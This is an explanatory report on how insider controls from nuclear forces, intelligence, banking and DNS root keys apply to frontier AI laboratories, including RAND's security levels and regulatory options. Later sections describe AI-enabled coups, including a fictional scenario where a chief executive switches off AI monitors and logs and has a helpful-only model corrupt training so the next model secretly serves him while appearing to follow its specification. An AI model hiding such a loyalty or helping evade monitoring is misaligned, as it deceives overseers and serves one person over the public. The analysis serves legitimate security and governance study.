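# Where insider-control precedents break down for frontier AI laboratories

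## How dangerous assets are guarded against insiders, and what an AI laboratory has to guard

Insider controls are the rules, devices and procedures an organization uses to try to stop or expose misuse by people it trusts. Nuclear forces, intelligence agencies and banks have used them for decades, and the operators of the internet's central cryptographic keys have used them since 2010. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now hold assets that may need similar protection. People disagree about how much of the older practice carries over. Some think most of it would work at a laboratory with modest changes. Others expect it to fail because a laboratory's own leaders may be the threat, and still others think only a state can enforce strong enough controls.

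An insider is anyone whose authorized access lets them misuse, steal or alter what an organization guards. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* also starts from access, and counts anyone who has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays the trust that came with their access. It adds that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person", so an AI system can be an insider too. The wider, access-based sense suits a discussion of controls better, because a control has to apply to everyone with access before anyone knows who will abuse it. It also covers apex insiders, the people at the top of an organization who can appoint, overrule or dismiss those who run the controls.

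Martin and Mercer explain that insiders are harder to stop than outsiders because they have legitimate access, they understand the organization and its security, and some have authority over their colleagues.

### Nuclear weapons

The best-known insider control is the two-person rule, under which no one may reach or use an asset without a second authorized person present or consenting. In American missile silos, the physical layout helps enforce the rule. A launch takes two keys, and according to *Two-man rule*, on the website The President and the Bomb, the locks are too far apart for one person to turn both keys in the short time allowed.

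The two-person rule covers maintenance and transport as well as launch. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present for any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. They must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) adds "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. A violation occurs in these zones as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing.

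Coded locks called permissive action links back up the human rule by keeping a warhead's arming circuits out of use until someone enters the right code. The Department of Defense claims only that these locks delay a deliberate unauthorized act, and it describes its safeguards as layers that together give acceptable but never absolute assurance.

Personnel screening is the remaining layer. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a designated official certifies each person who works with the weapons and then continues to monitor them. Where the job does not allow routine observation, that official can review medical, mental-health, police and employment records and credit reports. Everyone in the program must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and the official can suspend someone from nuclear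 duties without starting formal removal. Evaluation after hiring matters because, as Martin and Mercer note, most known insiders turned harmful after they joined rather than joining in order to do harm.

The units that hold the weapons do not set the safety rules. The military services may make the rules stricter but may not otherwise change them unilaterally, and inspectors must visit each unit at least every 24 months unless the Pentagon grants a waiver. A member of the armed forces who ignores the core provisions of the two-person rule breaks military law.

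### Intelligence

Intelligence agencies guard information, which a person can copy without removing the original, so they put most of their effort into choosing people, limiting what each person can see, and watching what they do with it. A security clearance is an official judgment, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to handle secrets up to a given level. The need-to-know principle then limits cleared people to the secrets their work requires. An analyst with a top-secret clearance who studies one country's missiles does not need the files on a spy in another country, and a well-built system will block access to them. Monitoring software records who opens, copies or prints a file. These records are best kept in a tamper-evident log, which lets an auditor detect any later deletion or alteration.

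Edward Snowden got past all of these controls in 2013. He was a contractor with a top-secret clearance who worked on computer systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. He copied a large collection of classified documents, flew to Hong Kong and gave them to journalists. People still argue over whether he was a whistleblower or a traitor, but the controls failed either way. His background investigation had not predicted what he would do. Need-to-know did little to restrain him, because system administrators have to move and back up files they have no reason to read, so his copying looked like normal work. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its system administrators, like the one nuclear crews had worked under for decades.

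### Banking

Banks rely on separation of duties, which means that whoever carries out an action does not also approve or record it. When a trader buys a bond, staff in a different department confirm the purchase with the seller, enter it in the books and pay for it. If the trader invented the trade, there will be no seller to confirm it. Position limits cap how much a trader can stake, and risk managers who do not answer to the trading desk measure the stakes and can order the trader to reduce them.

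Nick Leeson ran futures trading in Singapore for Barings, a London merchant bank, and also ran the office that settled the trades. He hid his losses in error account 88888. When they came to light in February 1995, they had reached about £827 million, more than the bank's capital, and Barings collapsed. Its internal auditors had warned in 1994 that Leeson held too much power, but management had not split his job.

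The collapse of Barings could be blamed on a control that the bank failed to apply. The French bank Société Générale did have separate control departments, but it still lost €4.9 billion on Jérôme Kerviel's trades in 2008. Kerviel had worked in one of those departments before he became a trader. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the risk of his real ones, then withdrew or replaced them before anyone could confirm them with the other party. Control staff questioned his trades many times and accepted his answers.

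### Cryptographic root keys

The domain name system turns website names into network addresses. Cryptographic signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends in one secret number, the private half of the root key. Whoever obtained it could help forged addresses pass as real across the internet. Public Technical Identifiers manages the key on behalf of its affiliate, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California.

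The key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can destroy its contents if someone tries to open it. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the operator never connects these modules to a network and powers them up only under strict procedures, in front of outside witnesses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. This is multi-party authorization, the general form of the two-person rule, in which a set number of designated people must approve an action before a system carries it out. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that operates a related key. A separate group of volunteers holds shares of the key that unlocks the backups, and recovering that key takes five of the seven shares.

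In IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a crypto officer's main duty is to travel to a ceremony once or twice a year with the key to a safe-deposit box. The box holds a smart card that helps activate the module. Every card has the PIN 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy because the protection comes from physical custody of the cards. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), on 30 April in Culpeper, Virginia, participants signed the next quarter's working key and destroyed two old modules. The operator broadcast the event live and later posted the annotated script, camera footage and computer logs.

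Unauthorized use is still possible despite the officers. The cards and the modules are kept in the same building, and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, points out that in an emergency ICANN staff could drill open the boxes, tear the sealed bags and activate the module on their own. One purpose of the ceremony is to let outsiders check that nobody has done so. The arrangement therefore helps stop a lone employee, but if the operator as a whole misused the module, it would mainly help outsiders find out.

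### Why a second custodian helps

A custodian is a person, or an AI system in a person's place, whose cooperation is needed to reach or use a guarded asset. Suppose that each of two custodians is corruptible with probability 1 in 100. The chance that both are corruptible is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first).

If the two people are independent, the second is just as likely to be corruptible whether or not the first is, so the last factor stays at 1 in 100 and the product is 1 in 10,000. Adding a second fallible person therefore cuts the risk a hundredfold.

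A common cause undoes this. The two custodians may answer to a boss who can order both of them to act, or they may share a grievance or a recruiter. Let β stand for the share of each custodian's corruptibility that comes from a cause acting on both at once, and p for the 1 in 100. Then, to a good approximation,

P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at zero, this gives 1 in 10,000 again. With β at one tenth, it gives about 1 in 925, so a fairly small shared influence makes the pair more than ten times as likely to fail. With β at one half, it gives about 1 in 200, and with β at one, it gives 1 in 100, the same as for a single custodian.

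Incompetence raises the risk in a similar way. If one custodian has a 1 in 100 chance of being corrupt, and the other is honest but overlooks one wrong act in ten, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the risk with two independent custodians who miss nothing. This is why the US Air Force requires each member of a pair to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.

The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. If each of seven officers is independently corruptible with probability 1 in 100, the chance that three particular officers all are is 1 in a million. But an attacker can look for any three, and there are 35 ways to choose them, so the chance that at least three are corruptible is about 1 in 30,000. Requiring five of the seven officers lowers the attacker's chance to roughly 1 in 500 million. However, losing three shares then locks everyone out, whereas a three-of-seven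 group still works with four members missing.

All of these figures assume independence, and much of the detail in the older rules exists to protect it. The Air Force does not let two people with only interim certification form a pair. The guards who control entry to a no-lone zone may not pair with anyone inside it, and the people who store and account for the tamper-evident seals may not install them. Crypto officers must come from unconnected organizations for the same reason. These rules try to prevent collusion, which IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* defines as cooperation with another insider or an outside adversary for an illegal or malicious purpose.

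The 1 in 100 figure is only an illustration. Martin and Mercer concede that many established personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them, and there is similar uncertainty in the nuclear field. In *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017), the Harvard policy analyst Matthew Bunn reviewed insider threats to Japan's nuclear sites and concluded that no one has all the answers about how best to protect against them.

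### What a laboratory guards

The asset that people usually have in mind is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file, hardware and serving software can run the model. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Some versions of a model are more dangerous if stolen than others. A laboratory may keep a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so an insider with access to it would not have to get around any refusals.

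The training pipeline is the data, code and feedback that turn a raw network into a finished model. Alteration is a greater danger here than theft. An insider could use the pipeline to give a model a secret loyalty, meaning an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests. Every later copy of the model would have the same loyalty.

Computing power is the most physical of the assets. An insider could not easily carry off the specialized chips that fill large data centers, but could divert part of their capacity to an unauthorized training run or to running thousands of copies of a model. Stolen weights for a large model are also of little use to a thief who lacks the hardware to run them.

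Laboratories also have to guard models that the public has not seen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and some of these systems may never be released. Internal deployment, meaning a laboratory's use of its own models, often happens before release and with fewer safeguards. It gives staff access to abilities that nobody outside has, and the company can apply those abilities to its most valuable work, including developing the next model. Stix and colleagues found that governance of this stage appeared to be absent in 2025. They acknowledge that there is little public information about how laboratories use their models internally, so outsiders cannot easily judge how large the governance gap is.

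The model specification states how a developer intends its model to behave and whose instructions the model should follow. A laboratory can publish the specification, but it needs to guard the power to change it. Altering a few sentences about whom the model should obey could affect every model the laboratory trains afterwards, and editing the document is a normal part of someone's job.

Nuclear guidance covers part of this list. The guide from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, addresses unauthorized removal and sabotage, which correspond to stolen weights and a corrupted pipeline. An engineer who asks a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack does neither, because the weights stay in place and the model works as designed. This misuse is closer to the unauthorized use of a weapon, except that engineers query the company's models all day as part of their work, while a nuclear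 crew almost never has reason to arm a warhead.

### Five conditions behind the older controls

The older controls depend on five conditions that their designers could mostly take for granted. An authority above the custodian can inspect and punish. The guarded object is countable, so a loss or an extra copy can be detected. The organization's leaders are trustworthy, or at least the controls treat them as trustworthy. The custodians are human, with careers, consciences and a fear of prison. Finally, the forbidden act is recognizable when it happens. The clearest case is a bright-line act, a single, identifiable act that a rule forbids outright, such as an unauthorized launch or transfer. The four fields depend on these conditions to different degrees.

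| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Intelligence | Banking | Root keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority above the custodian | Strong: command, inspectors, military law | Strong: government, courts, legislature | Strong: supervisors and courts | Weak: contract, auditors, public witnesses |
| Countable object | Strong: weapons move against receipts | Weak: documents copy easily | Partial: the books must match the other side's | Strong: few copies, all in sealed devices or cards |
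| Trusted top | Strong | Strong | Strong: managers must want the limits to hold | Weak: outsiders hold the credentials |
| Human custodians | Strong | Strong | Partial: software enforces many limits | Strong |
| Recognizable forbidden act | Strong: arming or release without a valid order | Weak: theft can look like routine copying | Partial: false entries can hide a breach | Strong: any signature outside the script |

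Nuclear controls are the most demanding in the table because they use all five conditions, so a laboratory that adopted all the nuclear rules would need substitutes for any conditions it lacks. In the United States, the trusted top is one person, the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Two properties that seem to set AI laboratories apart already appear in the table. A root key is a string of digits, as easy to copy as any other file once it leaves its device. The operator keeps it in a handful of modules and backup cards so that the copies can be counted. IANA's policy treats a new key as compromised and bars its use if the chain of custody breaks for even one backup on its way to a vault. Model weights would be harder to confine this way, since a laboratory has to run them on many machines to serve its customers.

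Banks are private companies that compete with one another, yet they pay risk staff to say no to profitable trades. They do this partly because a banking supervisor can fine them or take away their license. A private company can have strict insider controls as long as someone outside it has that kind of power over it.

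## The view that existing insider controls carry over

Some people who work on AI security think that the older controls are sound and that laboratories have yet to apply them fully. On this view, a badly guarded laboratory is like Barings, where auditors had pointed out the weakness and managers did not fix it. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), saying that protecting the weights takes no new fundamental science and is among the most tractable problems in AI safety. Ladish was talking about theft by foreign states, but the argument is easier to make about insiders because organizations have guarded against disloyal staff for much longer.

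Laboratories also have an advantage over intelligence agencies. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. An engineer could memorize a model's basic design, but not its weights. Most people who use the weights never need to read the whole file, so a laboratory can let them run the model through software that makes copying hard.

### RAND's five security levels

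Much of the discussion uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024) on how to protect weights from different attackers. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A defense usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

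| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training, and no more access than a job requires |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Logs of sensitive actions, but no specific defense against insiders |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, multi-party authorization, an insider threat program |
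| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors and other people of influence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Measures meant to stop them begin at SL3, where a laboratory cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, and it pays an outside team to test whether an insider could steal them. It also maintains two independent layers of security, in case someone knows how to get past one.

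These measures closely resemble controls in the older fields. A shorter access list applies the need-to-know principle, and the supervised access at SL5 is similar to a no-lone zone.

The SL4 controls come closest to covering a laboratory's leadership. The laboratory must vet investors and other influential people, and give its security team the power to resist pressure from the rest of the company.

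Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on SL4 and SL5. Their opinions ranged from believing that SL3 would already stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

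People who think the controls carry over can accept most of this uncertainty, because it mainly concerns hostile states. At SL3, the security level that covers insiders, the experts disagreed mostly about details. But one of those details was how many people should be on the access list, which RAND treats as critical to stopping insiders.

### The levels that laboratories have reached

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The most recent estimate comes from *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which discusses Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos and places frontier AI companies broadly at SL3. If that is right, laboratories now have roughly the controls that RAND recommends against insiders.

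Other sources suggest the same. A later RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the technical ideas behind a model. It notes that most frontier developers may already be taking the lower-level measures, since these closely match good industry practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares twelve developers' policies and finds that protecting model weights is a common component. However, a published policy does not show that a developer follows it, and Thiergart cautioned that the laboratories' actual levels are not public.

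A single rating can also hide a weakness against insiders. RAND puts disgruntled employees and outside criminal groups in the same class because they cost about as much to stop, but the measures that stop them only partly overlap. A laboratory that keeps hackers out could therefore look like an SL3 company even though its engineers can approve their own access to the weights. RAND warns that spending more on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

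Work on the highest level, SL5, is at an earlier stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for it. Ladish thought companies' own incentives might lead them to reach SL3 or even SL4, but not SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of an AI company's budget. His reasoning suggests that someone outside the laboratories would have to require the more expensive controls.

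### Private firms that already work under outside rules

Many private firms already have to meet security rules that outsiders set. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examines how such rules work in the United States. It counts seven compliance regimes, although its overview lists eight. The regimes cover nuclear power plants, hazardous chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and contractors who hold classified or sensitive defense information. The study draws on a literature review and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI laboratories at the time.

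Government agencies and industry bodies created most of these regimes because they thought the market would not make firms spend enough on security. A successful attack on a nuclear or chemical plant, for example, could do most of its damage to people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for preventing it.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs four elements to work: institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement.

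Institutional capacity means that the overseer has enough legal authority, staff and expertise. For years the electricity industry's standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked Congress for stronger powers and received them in 2005. In health care, the government had the authority but too few people to use it. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose, and the rules cover more than a million organizations.

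Requirements can specify exact measures or set a result and let each firm decide how to reach it. Contractors who hold classified information have to follow detailed procedures, while each chemical plant wrote its own plan for meeting 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Detailed rules are easier to check, but they can encourage firms to comply without thinking about security. Flexible rules suit a wider range of sites, but the overseer has to judge whether each plan is good enough.

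The study's evidence on verification gives the most support to the view that controls work when someone checks them. The US health department at first relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Similarly, audits in 2019 found that Pentagon contractors who had vouched for their own compliance did not consistently apply the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract. In both cases, organizations had not followed existing rules, and supporters of this view say the same of laboratories.

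Enforcement gives firms a reason to comply. An overseer can fine a firm, take away its license or contract, or publish its failures. Most overseers first order a correction and save punishment for serious, repeated or willful violations. Losing a license is an especially strong threat to a nuclear plant, which cannot operate without one. A contractor, by contrast, can give up classified work if it finds the secrecy rules too burdensome.

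Some of these regimes deal directly with insiders. The chemical program required plants to screen employees against the government's terrorist watchlist. It identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to a site. The program's legal authority expired in 2023. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could also help vet laboratory staff.

### Four options for AI laboratories

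Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to design four options for AI and rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how well it would limit the burden on industry.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Limits burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law binds all developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
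| Authorization for federal use | Developers must meet a standard to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, and agencies offer intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | High |

The ratings mostly depend on how easily a developer can opt out. A company that sells nothing to the government could ignore the federal purchasing rules, and any company could decline to join a consortium. Stricter voluntary schemes will attract fewer developers. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that an industry body might partly compensate for this, because its members may know which measures give the most protection for the least cost.

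Under the government-enforced option, a regulator in the Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power they use to train their models. The strictest rules would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who would have to submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo regular audits and government hacking tests. In the study's example, a critical violation brings a $10 million fine and might add $5 million a day, with total fines capped at perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. For a laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue, the cap would be $400 million, which the fines would reach after 78 days. A rich laboratory might choose to pay, so the regulator's power to halt training or deployment could matter more than the fines.

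The ratings are the researchers' judgments. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which existing regime produces the best security, because too little public data exists on how secure the regulated firms are. Their study is therefore better evidence about what makes firms follow security rules than about how much harm the rules prevent.

The study still supports the limited conclusion that private ownership alone does not make insider controls unworkable. Like banks, private companies that run reactors, store dangerous chemicals or hold state secrets do so under rules that outsiders enforce. Oversight might even be easier for AI than for health care, because there are only a few frontier laboratories and a regulator could watch each one closely. But the older regimes rely on legal powers that no overseer of the AI industry had when Mitch and colleagues wrote. Even the industry-run bodies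 for electricity and payment cards depended on government-backed authority to enforce their rules.

### Whether outside rules reach the chief executive

The precedents are less helpful when the insider runs the company. Existing regimes mainly protect assets from thieves, saboteurs and careless staff, and Mitch and colleagues say little about a chief executive who misuses something the company owns. Their government-enforced option aims to prevent misuse of models as well as theft, but its sample security standard is about stopping foreign states from gaining unauthorized access to the weights. It would not stop a chief executive, whose access is authorized.

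The leaders of a nuclear power company have nothing obvious to gain from a release of radiation, but a laboratory's chief executive might gain a great deal from the private use of a model that nobody else has. A laboratory also owns its weights and normally decides for itself who may run them, whereas the government controls the classified information that its contractors hold. Patient records are a closer precedent, because US law limits what a hospital itself may do with them.

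RAND's security levels have a similar limit, because the 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights and leaves out tampering and the misuse of legitimate access. Suppose a chief executive asks a small team to run a helpful-only model for a private project. Two people approve the request, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the log records an authorized session. A laboratory could meet every requirement of SL5 and still allow this. The second approval would add little protection if the chief executive could dismiss both approvers.

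Supporters reply that outside inspection binds leaders too. The US nuclear regulator can suspend a plant's license whether or not its chief executive agrees. Under the government-enforced option for AI, inspectors would interview a laboratory's executives and compare its security plan with what they found on site. Employees could confidentially report a violation or a falsified record to the regulator, with legal protection against retaliation, and the report could trigger an investigation. A chief executive who needed a team's help to break the rules would therefore have to trust everyone on it to stay silent. The rules on classified information and patient records also allow prison sentences for some deliberate violations.

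This is a good answer to a leader who breaks a written rule or lies to an inspector. A leader running the private project in the example might do neither, because the proposed rules mostly govern how a laboratory protects its models and leave the owner free to decide how to use them. A regulator could add a rule on use, such as requiring someone outside the chief executive's control to approve any use of a helpful-only model and then check the logs. The regimes in the study give little guidance on how well such a rule would work, since most were not designed to control what owners do with their own assets.

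Inspection may also be too slow. The proposed regulator would usually start with a correction plan allowing, for example, 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. A careless company could use that time to repair its security, but a leader who is deliberately misusing a model could use it to finish. The regulator could suspend operations sooner in severe cases if it found out in time.

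## The view that the controls fail because the leadership is the threat

Some researchers think the case that matters most is a chief executive misusing a model, which is an awkward exception for people who think the older controls carry over. These researchers argue that if AI becomes better than human experts at hacking, strategic planning and weapons design, whoever controls it might be able to take over a country. The people with the most control could be the leaders of the laboratory that built it.

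Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to help seize power over a state. The researchers think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

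A coup normally needs help from many people, any of whom can refuse. Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could give models secret loyalties that outsiders would struggle to detect. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves, leaving everyone else without the means to stop them.

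Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI far more capable than the models available then. They still wanted work on protections to start immediately, because the dangerous abilities might arrive quickly and good rules would take time to design.

### Why executives are harder to control than engineers

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain how executives can escape ordinary controls. Senior leaders can often override security measures, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might expose them.

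Suppose an engineer asks to use a helpful-only model with the logging turned off. The security team would probably refuse, and the request would look suspicious. A chief executive who asked for the same thing could say that monitoring slows his work or creates legal risks for the company. Forethought expects leaders to make such arguments and thinks employees would struggle to stop them.

A chief executive can also choose whom to ask. As an illustration, 50 employees might have the power to approve a certain kind of access, with two required to agree. If each employee independently has a one in ten chance of agreeing to anything the chief executive wants, the chance that at least two would comply is about 97 percent. The two-person rule would do little to stop a leader who knew which employees to approach. A leader who asked the wrong person might be reported, but he could reduce that risk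 by appointing approvers he trusts.

Banerjee and Aarne cite three corporate scandals as precedents. Theranos, a blood-testing company, misled investors about what its technology could do. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and the energy company Enron hid its debts through false accounting. These deceptions lasted for years at companies that had lawyers and boards, so they are good evidence that internal review can fail when senior people are involved. They are weaker evidence about whether an executive would try to seize political power. All three were eventually exposed, but a leader with a powerful enough model might not need years to seize power.

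Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with a model and rate insiders as "moderately likely" to do so. They also warn about junior engineers, who work directly on the training data and weights and attract less attention than executives. Forethought, by contrast, considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat. They disagree partly because Banerjee and Aarne considered every kind of tampering, including sabotage by a rival country, while Forethought asked who might use AI to take over.

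The law may also deter an executive less than it deters a spy. US economic espionage law clearly applies to an insider who works for a foreign government. But as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main computer-crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

### Kastner's scenario

The most detailed account of how a leader might get past the controls is a work of fiction, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Kastner wrote it in October 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI.

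The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where AI systems do most of the research. The chief executive believes AI far beyond human ability is close. He expects the government to panic when it realizes this, and perhaps to nationalize his company or regulate it out of existence. He wants a good future for humanity, but he also likes being in control, and he decides he cannot let the government push him aside.

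He wonders whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill, and he is uncomfortable asking his engineers to do something that might be treason. But he has access to a helpful-only model that keeps no record of their conversations, and he uses it to work out what stands in his way. The main obstacle is a set of AI monitors that watch the research and alert human staff to suspicious activity. The company built these monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers.

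Over the next month, the chief executive gathers administrative permissions. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he claims to be running a confidential investigation into insider threats. He asks a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams for the access he still lacks. The spy scare has made everyone secretive, and the teams barely talk to one another. With some monitors and logs switched off, copies of the helpful-only model corrupt the training of the company's next model. The new model appears to follow its specification, but its real goal is to serve the chief executive. In the rest of the story, he gradually turns this advantage into political power.

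In this case, the chief executive uses an investigation into insiders, itself an insider control, as a cover story. Secrecy is normal in a spy hunt, so the employees have little reason to find his requests strange. They can help with a coup without supporting it or even knowing about it.

Kastner's scenario leaves open whether the older controls would work if a company applied them to its leader. In a footnote, Kastner explains that a more mature company would have given the chief executive only the access he needed, divided duties more carefully and used more multi-party authorization. OpenBrain never made security a priority because it worried about slowing research. People who think the controls carry over could therefore see OpenBrain as another Barings. One reader asked for a version of the story in which the company has good safeguards against its chief executive, to see whether he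 could still succeed.

The two views differ over who would impose such safeguards. A security team can write a rule that limits the chief executive's access, but he can usually repeal it unless a board or an outside authority prevents him. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends, which include separation of duties and other familiar insider controls, but it gives several reasons for adopting them anyway. A company cannot abolish government oversight on its own, and a leader would find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone down. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not dismantle working controls to get it.

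Kastner's chief executive seems to be an opportunist of this kind. He starts by talking the idea over with a model he can already use in private, and becomes more convinced as they talk. If the company had logged those conversations and someone outside his control had reviewed them, he might have gone no further. A safeguard that a determined leader could remove can still be useful if it makes the first step harder.

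### The estimates and their assumptions

The scenario depends on four main assumptions. Developers have learned to give AI the goals they intend. Nobody can reliably check what a model's goals are, so a secret loyalty stays hidden. One company in one country has a commanding lead. Its chief executive wants power and is willing to take it.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to give a model the right goals without a way to check them. He adds that AI safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about the first assumption than many people at the companies.

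Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI does not itself take over. The estimate would be higher if it included small groups of conspirators. That assumption matters when comparing the range with other forecasts. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 percent, for example, the overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator would be 70 percent of the team's figures, or 1.4 to 14 percent.

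These percentages are judgments, because nobody has a record of similar cases from which to calculate a rate. Even within one small team, the highest guess is ten times the lowest.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He explained it by imagining two uncertain steps with a probability of about 40 percent each, which would give 16 percent rather than 10. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

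Davidson's estimate only weakly supports the other team's, because it covers a different set of events and the two groups influenced each other. Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's work and thanked all three of its authors for feedback. He also thanked Banerjee, whose later report with Aarne cites Kastner's scenario. The similar conclusions in these sources therefore should not count as several independent findings.

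People inside the industry have shared the worry for longer. The AI Futures Project cites emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In one, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company's goal was partly to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let the email's recipient become a dictator if he chose to.

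### The president's exemption from the two-person rule

Nuclear forces have a similar weakness at the top, because the two-person rule binds launch crews but not the president.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains what happens after the president orders a launch. The president confirms his identity with a code printed on a card. A command center, probably the one at the Pentagon, then sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters to the launch crews. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, who check the message against codes from a locked safe. Each crew's two keys together count as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused.

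This arrangement prevents one crew from starting a war on its own and a few officers from blocking a president's order. The codes show that the order is genuine, but not whether the president has good reasons for giving it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of Congress or military leaders to order a nuclear launch, and neither can overrule him. Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officials certify that launch officers are fit for duty, but nobody does this for the president. Knight-Boyle mentions Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and erratic behavior before his resignation as one reason people worry about the president's sole authority.

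The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a control on other insiders. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that Harry Truman took this authority at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. The written order to use atomic bombs on Japan had cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff. In 1948, the National Security Council made the president's authority official policy. The change reduced the danger from a rogue general but did not protect against a president who misused the authority.

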